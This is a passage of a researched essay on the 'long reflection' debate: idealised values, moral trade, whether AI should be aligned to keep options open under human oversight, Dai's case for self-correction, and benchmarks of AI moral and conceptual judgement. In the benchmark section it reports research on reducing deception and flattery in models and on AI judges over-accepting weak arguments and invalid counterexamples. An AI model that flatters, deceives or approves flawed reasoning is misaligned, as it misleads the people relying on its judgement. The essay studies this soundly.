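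Full information, the seemingly obvious standard for the deliberation, would require a mind vastly larger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and cannot explain why to the original Joe, who would have preferred happy puppies. It is unclear whether galaxy Joe has discovered something valuable or gone wrong. Even with full information, a person's final values may depend on the order in which they read the same books. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether reading it counts as learning or as brainwashing.

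A person could choose whichever procedure for reflecting on their values they now trust, but then they could never discover that they had trusted the wrong one. Choosing the procedure that their idealised self would endorse is circular, because they would already need a procedure to work out who that idealised self is. Many procedures would also pass that test, since even someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might look back on the brainwashing as enlightenment.

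The same worry applies to Ord's hope for a consensus that people in a thousand years would accept. Those people would have grown up in the society the reflection produced, so they might well approve of its results even if the process had been bad. Agreement among people who had developed separately would be better evidence, which is a point in favour of MacAskill's diverse societies.

Carlsmith thinks reflection can still correct mistakes of fact, and that nearly all of his plausible idealised selves would agree that torturing cats is a mistake. Beyond that, he thinks, people have to create their values by choosing, and they can treat their idealised selves as advisers without having to obey them. Gloor thinks the process lies somewhere between discovering values and creating them. On either account, people would partly create the result of a long reflection, and if humanity only waited to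 discover the answer, it might never get one.

### Convergence or compromise

The reflection could end in moral convergence, or in a compromise between people who still disagree. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that, even in good conditions, most people with power will both come to hold the right view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

They think today's agreement is a poor guide to future agreement. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for nearly any purpose. Once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly, even hedonists and people who value satisfied preferences could pursue different outcomes, because a life of uniform bliss might leave hardly any preferences to satisfy. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now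 disapprove of it. Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as walkers who set out from one spot in different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

Past moral progress gives only limited comfort. Much of it came from oppressed groups speaking up for themselves, which chickens cannot do, and future people may create digital minds designed never to complain.

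Their main argument applies whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, people may find the right view so alien that they don't care about it, or they may avoid learning it because they suspect it would make demands on them. If anti-realism is true, nothing would lead different people to the same answer. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

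Ord had told 80,000 Hours that if people could not resolve their disagreements, they should aim for the best compromise they could achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse now think compromise is the most likely way to reach a very good future. They rely on moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care about less. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation in the Milky Way and care little about anywhere else, while 1% want as much wellbeing as possible and do not mind where it is. The 1% could take nearly all of the other galaxies within reach, and both groups would get almost everything they wanted. Groups can also share the same resources. For example, if one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create beings who have both.

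Trade works much less well when both sides want as much as possible of different things. If the 1% faced a majority that also wanted every galaxy, and no shared project satisfied both, they could expect only about 1% of what they hoped for. Similar values can even make a bargain harder, as when two groups both want to devote everything to worship but worship different gods. The EA Forum's *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* describes another hard case, in which some people want the future to stay recognisably human and others want radically different successors to take over. The first group can leave distant galaxies to the others if it sees an inhuman future as merely lacking value, but dividing up space will not satisfy it if it sees such a future as bad wherever it is.

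Several things could spoil these trades. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. On views that give great weight to bad outcomes, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody to bargain for the right view. A majority could ban things it does not value but a minority values highly. People may also vote to show loyalty to their group instead of judging the question.

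MacAskill has changed his own estimate in response to these arguments. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, and in 2025 settled on 5% to 10%.

The timing of the bargain also matters. Most people's wants today are modest by cosmic standards, so a deal could satisfy them with a small share of the available resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that once people are very rich, they may have only wants that grow with their resources, which are much harder to reconcile. Groups might therefore find it easier to agree on how to share the galaxies before a long reflection than after it, but an early agreement would bind them before they had worked out what they wanted the galaxies for.

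## What the long reflection implies for what AI should be aligned to

Aligning an AI system means making it pursue the aims it should. If humanity has not yet worked out what is valuable, nobody can simply write those aims down, and a superintelligence that pursued the wrong ones might make the mistake permanent.

### Postponing the question of values

In a 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, which MichaelA quotes at length, MacAskill separated the control problem from the question of where society ought to be going. The control problem is how to make AI systems do what people intend, so that they could safely run an economy, for example. MacAskill argued that people need to solve this problem before they rely on powerful AI. His advice on society's direction was to "punt it", leaving the decision to the long reflection.

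MacAskill described telling obedient and very capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it as "quite a reckless thing to do", even though he is sympathetic to moral realism and so thinks there may be an answer to find. It would stake the whole future on a conclusion that people might be unable to check. He would prefer AI systems to do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new experiences that could teach people something about morality, while people went on judging what was right. He also allowed for a gradual transfer of these judgements to AI, perhaps over a very long time.

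On this view, AI should be aligned to keep humanity's options open and support reflection, rather than to carry out a final theory of value. Such a system would help design a new drug or explain the best argument against its user's religion, but it would refuse to launch a self-copying probe.

Aligning an AI to preserve options is still a substantive choice of values. Nearly every action closes off some options, so the system needs a way to tell which ones matter. Suppose a distant galaxy could be used in two ways. The first is worth 100 on moral view X and nothing on view Y, and the second is worth nothing on X and 100 on Y. A system with 60% credence in X that acted at once would choose the first use, for an expected value of 60. If it waited until people had learned which view was right, it would get 100, so keeping the choice open is worth 40. But a system certain of X would assign no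 value to waiting. Designers who want an AI to preserve options therefore have to decide which moral views it should give some credence to.

Aligning AI to keep options open also requires deciding whose options count. A perfectly controlled AI keeps open the options of whoever controls it, so if one company or government controls it, solving the control problem could make lock-in easier. MacAskill considered dividing the universe equally among the ten billion or so people alive, who could then trade. He expected this to turn out pretty well, but not necessarily as well as possible, since many people might miss the correct moral view if there is one. It would also give nothing to animals or to people not yet born.

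Anthropic addresses some of the same questions in the constitution it released in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. It asks Claude to treat moral questions as open and to spread its confidence over several views instead of adopting one fixed theory. For now, it wants Claude to generally put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Anthropic also urges extreme caution about giving AI systems power that nobody could later take back. However, a company's oversight of its own models is very different from the judgement of humanity as a whole.

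### Reflection before or after superintelligence

In a 2020 online question-and-answer session, a reader asked Ord how a long reflection could be compatible with aligned AI. The reader argued that an aligned AI could speed up whatever reflection people still needed, so the process would not be long. And if the builders had to know what to align the AI to, people would have to do most of their reflecting before building it.

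In 2026, in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai again asked Ord whether the long reflection would come before or after superintelligence. Ord answered that he had imagined it coming before, and thought that MacAskill had too. He argued that humanity does not have to take the risk of building superintelligence, and that in an ideally managed world people would instead develop many narrower and safer tools, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematical software Mathematica. MacAskill's early descriptions do not easily fit this account, because they include "vast intelligence compared to what we have now" and a gradual transfer of moral judgement to machines.

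MacAskill now plans explicitly for the period after superintelligence. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as an intermediate stage in which society is on course for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares this to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but can still climb to higher ground and look around. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia, and he leaves room for others.

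MacAskill contrasts this approach with two alternatives. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, although their descendants usually find the ideal appalling. Others would solve the most urgent problems one at a time without any larger picture, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. He thinks this will not be enough when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once, because people will have to make choices such as whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

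MacAskill's own proposal starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things such as health and freedom of thought that rational people want whatever else they want. Similarly, a society might want material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe, whatever future it was aiming for. MacAskill adds conditions that would help it choose a direction, including open options and debates in which better arguments win. The list is provisional and does not yet rank its items, so it cannot settle whether to move quickly, which would bring abundance sooner, or cautiously, which would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

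A third proposal keeps the reflection but makes it much shorter. Aldred reported in the 2024 reading list that some unpublished discussions took seriously a reflection lasting only weeks. The 2026 essay *For A Deep Reflection*, by a writer who works with MacAskill at Forethought, argues that once AI can do intellectual work quickly and cheaply, a few years of AI-assisted reflection might achieve more than humans could in a thousand years. According to the essay, this does not depend on moral realism, because careful thought can improve decisions even if morality is not objective.

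The model from the first section shows why speed is attractive. At the level of risk Ord estimated in 2020, which made a 10,000-year reflection hopeless, a five-year reflection would have to improve the future by only 0.9% to be worth the risk. Even if those five years carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the required improvement would be about 11%. A short reflection therefore does not require achieving existential security first, which is one of the hardest parts of Ord's plan.

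But speed makes it harder to meet MacAskill's condition that humans do the judging. Somebody who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through about 130 million words in three years, a tiny part of what the AI systems could write. People would have to rely on summaries, which would give whoever wrote them a great deal of influence. Three years is also too short for a new generation to grow up and question what its parents took for granted, while a thousand years would allow dozens of generations to do so.

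One reader of the essay objected that any step of reasoning may contain an error, so people who think for a long time without testing their ideas against the world are likely to go badly wrong. If each step is 99% reliable, a chain of a hundred steps has only a 37% chance of containing no errors. The reader would rather reflect while expanding into space, which would let people test their ideas, but some of those tests would be irreversible.

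Each order requires something different to go well. Ord's requires that nobody build superintelligence for perhaps thousands of years. MacAskill observes that many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build it, and a ban would cost them far more than a ban on interstellar probes would. Planning to reflect after superintelligence is built avoids that problem, but it assumes that the builders solve the control problem on the first try and that whoever then holds power chooses to hold back. The fast version needs all of this, plus AI whose moral reasoning people have good reason to trust.

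### Dai's case for self-correction

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, published in July 2026, Dai objects to all these plans on the same ground, that humans themselves are unsafe. Dai argues that they cannot safely build powerful AI, oversee it or serve as its alignment target (the people whose values it follows). An AI that did exactly what people wanted would act on their faults with far greater power than they have. Dai dislikes the name "long reflection" because it suggests that people mainly lack time to think.

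Dai lists eight human flaws. People have no workable moral theory, because consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics all have serious problems. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and they do not realise how bad. Dai's evidence includes the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder meant to fund effective altruism. In practice, morality is partly a competition for status that discourages careful philosophy, and people care a lot about power and rank, which one person can gain only if another loses. Flattery, hero worship and plausible arguments easily mislead them. They do not understand what philosophy is, so they do not know how to get better at it. They also underestimate how many of these problems there are and put too much faith in partial solutions, such as aligning AI to a favourite moral theory.

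More time would not fix these flaws, because several of them impair people's ability to reflect. People who overrate their own judgement will stop reflecting too soon. Those who gain status by defending the approved view will have more time to defend it in a longer debate. Someone who is easily flattered may be worse off after years of conversation with an AI that aims to please. Dai chose these flaws because they seem hard to correct even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence.

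Dai hopes that people have somehow made progress on them anyway, over a very long time. Humanity should therefore preserve the conditions that allowed this and give nobody the power to end that progress permanently. One commenter offered a less mysterious explanation, that machines made slavery less useful and cameras made it riskier for public figures to behave badly. If that fully explains the progress, people have hardly changed, and we have no reason to expect more unless technology happens to keep making better behavior advantageous.

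Ord replied that he endorses both ideas and sees them "as parts of the same thing". He took Dai's list as a description of how people would have to change during a long reflection. He would add to the list scientific knowledge of what humanity can achieve and the drawbacks of each route. He was unsure how to clearly define what it means for humans to be bad at philosophy.

He was also more optimistic. Over the last three thousand years, humanity made dramatic moral progress without any formal structure, even though few people were free to think about moral questions and those few were often cut off from one another. If people remove the traps and allow enough time, he wrote, "we should get there". Ideally this would take thousands of years, and he has calculated that humanity could wait millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future.

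The historical record only partly supports Ord. Slavery was legal somewhere for nearly all of those three thousand years, and people could eventually abolish it because no slaveholding society had the power to make it permanent. A society with that power could lock in such a wrong during a single bad century. Ord tries to address this by requiring that people first remove the traps. Dai still thinks security can come only after most of the correction, because flawed people might derail the process or end it too soon.

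Part of this disagreement is about words. Dai counts both of these failures as possible existential catastrophes, whereas in 2020 Ord put a humanity that survives and then chooses badly in a separate category. Humanity can therefore be secure in Ord's sense while it is still likely to choose badly, but not in Dai's, so for Dai security has to come late. They also disagree on the practical question of whether people can block the irreversible mistakes before becoming wiser.

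Another commenter suggested that AI should instead avoid pushing any set of values too far. People would begin with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty, and might even tie the process to the values of 2026. The commenter reasoned that if nearly everybody later held values that people in 2026 would hate, something had probably gone wrong, but conceded that earlier civilisations with the same rule would have locked in the obedience of wives to their husbands. Tying the process to present values would therefore block moral progress as effectively as it protects against corruption.

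### How much AI can help with moral questions

Plans for a short reflection depend on AI being good at ethics, and its recent successes in mathematics are weak evidence that it is. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if people can make progress on it by argument but have no accessible right answer to compare with and no agreed method for settling it. Ethics is one of their main examples. AI is now rapidly solving very hard open problems in mathematics, as Hall and Myers note in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), but mathematical questions are not conceptual in this sense. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and there is no comparable way to check a moral theory such as utilitarianism.

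AI research on alignment shows a similar divide. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in other models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods were scored on public benchmarks, without relying on human judgement.

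In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge research proposals, a skill that is harder to score. They asked AI safety researchers to rate proposals written by a model, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their ratings. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so even 60% is hard to tell from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs that answered different research questions. Two other leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance.

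This is only indirect evidence about ethics. The proposals were for experiments, which someone could eventually run. The test also kept only cases where experts had a clear preference, whereas a long reflection would need help most where thoughtful people disagree. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model did little thinking, too little for either to form a considered opinion.

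*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer test. Sixty per cent of the index measures how well models judge arguments against a stated position, on subjects that include philosophy and AI risk. The rest covers decision theory and logical consistency, such as whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91, and scores had risen steadily since late 2024. Yet Opus 5 had done little better than guess on TASTE. Unless the TASTE result is noise, a model can be good at judging arguments and still be poor at judging what is worth investigating.

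Hall and Myers found a related gap in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published but mostly failed to choose better questions. This matters for a long reflection because people would need help noticing moral questions they had failed to ask, as well as answering the familiar ones.

An older model's error shows how a moral argument can fool an AI judge. The argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is wrong because that premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which says that all of her beliefs, including the moral ones, are true. Cooper and colleagues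 (2025) gave the objection almost no credit for strength, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9 out of 1.

Letting models think for longer does not always help. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), models looked for counterexamples to a philosopher's simple definitions of 20 everyday concepts, such as "friend" and "to lie", and repaired the definitions. Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy stopped improving after the second round. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%, so the models were increasingly fixing faults that did not exist. The judge was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which accepted 60% of the counterexamples in a sample where human raters accepted 32%. These models are older than the best of late 2026, and the human raters often disagreed among themselves. Still, the experiment is a small version of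 a fast reflection, in which AI systems would refine and approve one another's philosophy.

Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models' scores for judging arguments will start to level off near their ceiling in about August 2027. But a perfect score would mean only that a model reproduced the human ratings, and Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. If developers trained an AI adviser to match those ratings and billions of people consulted it, one researcher's sense of what makes a good argument could shape the whole reflection.
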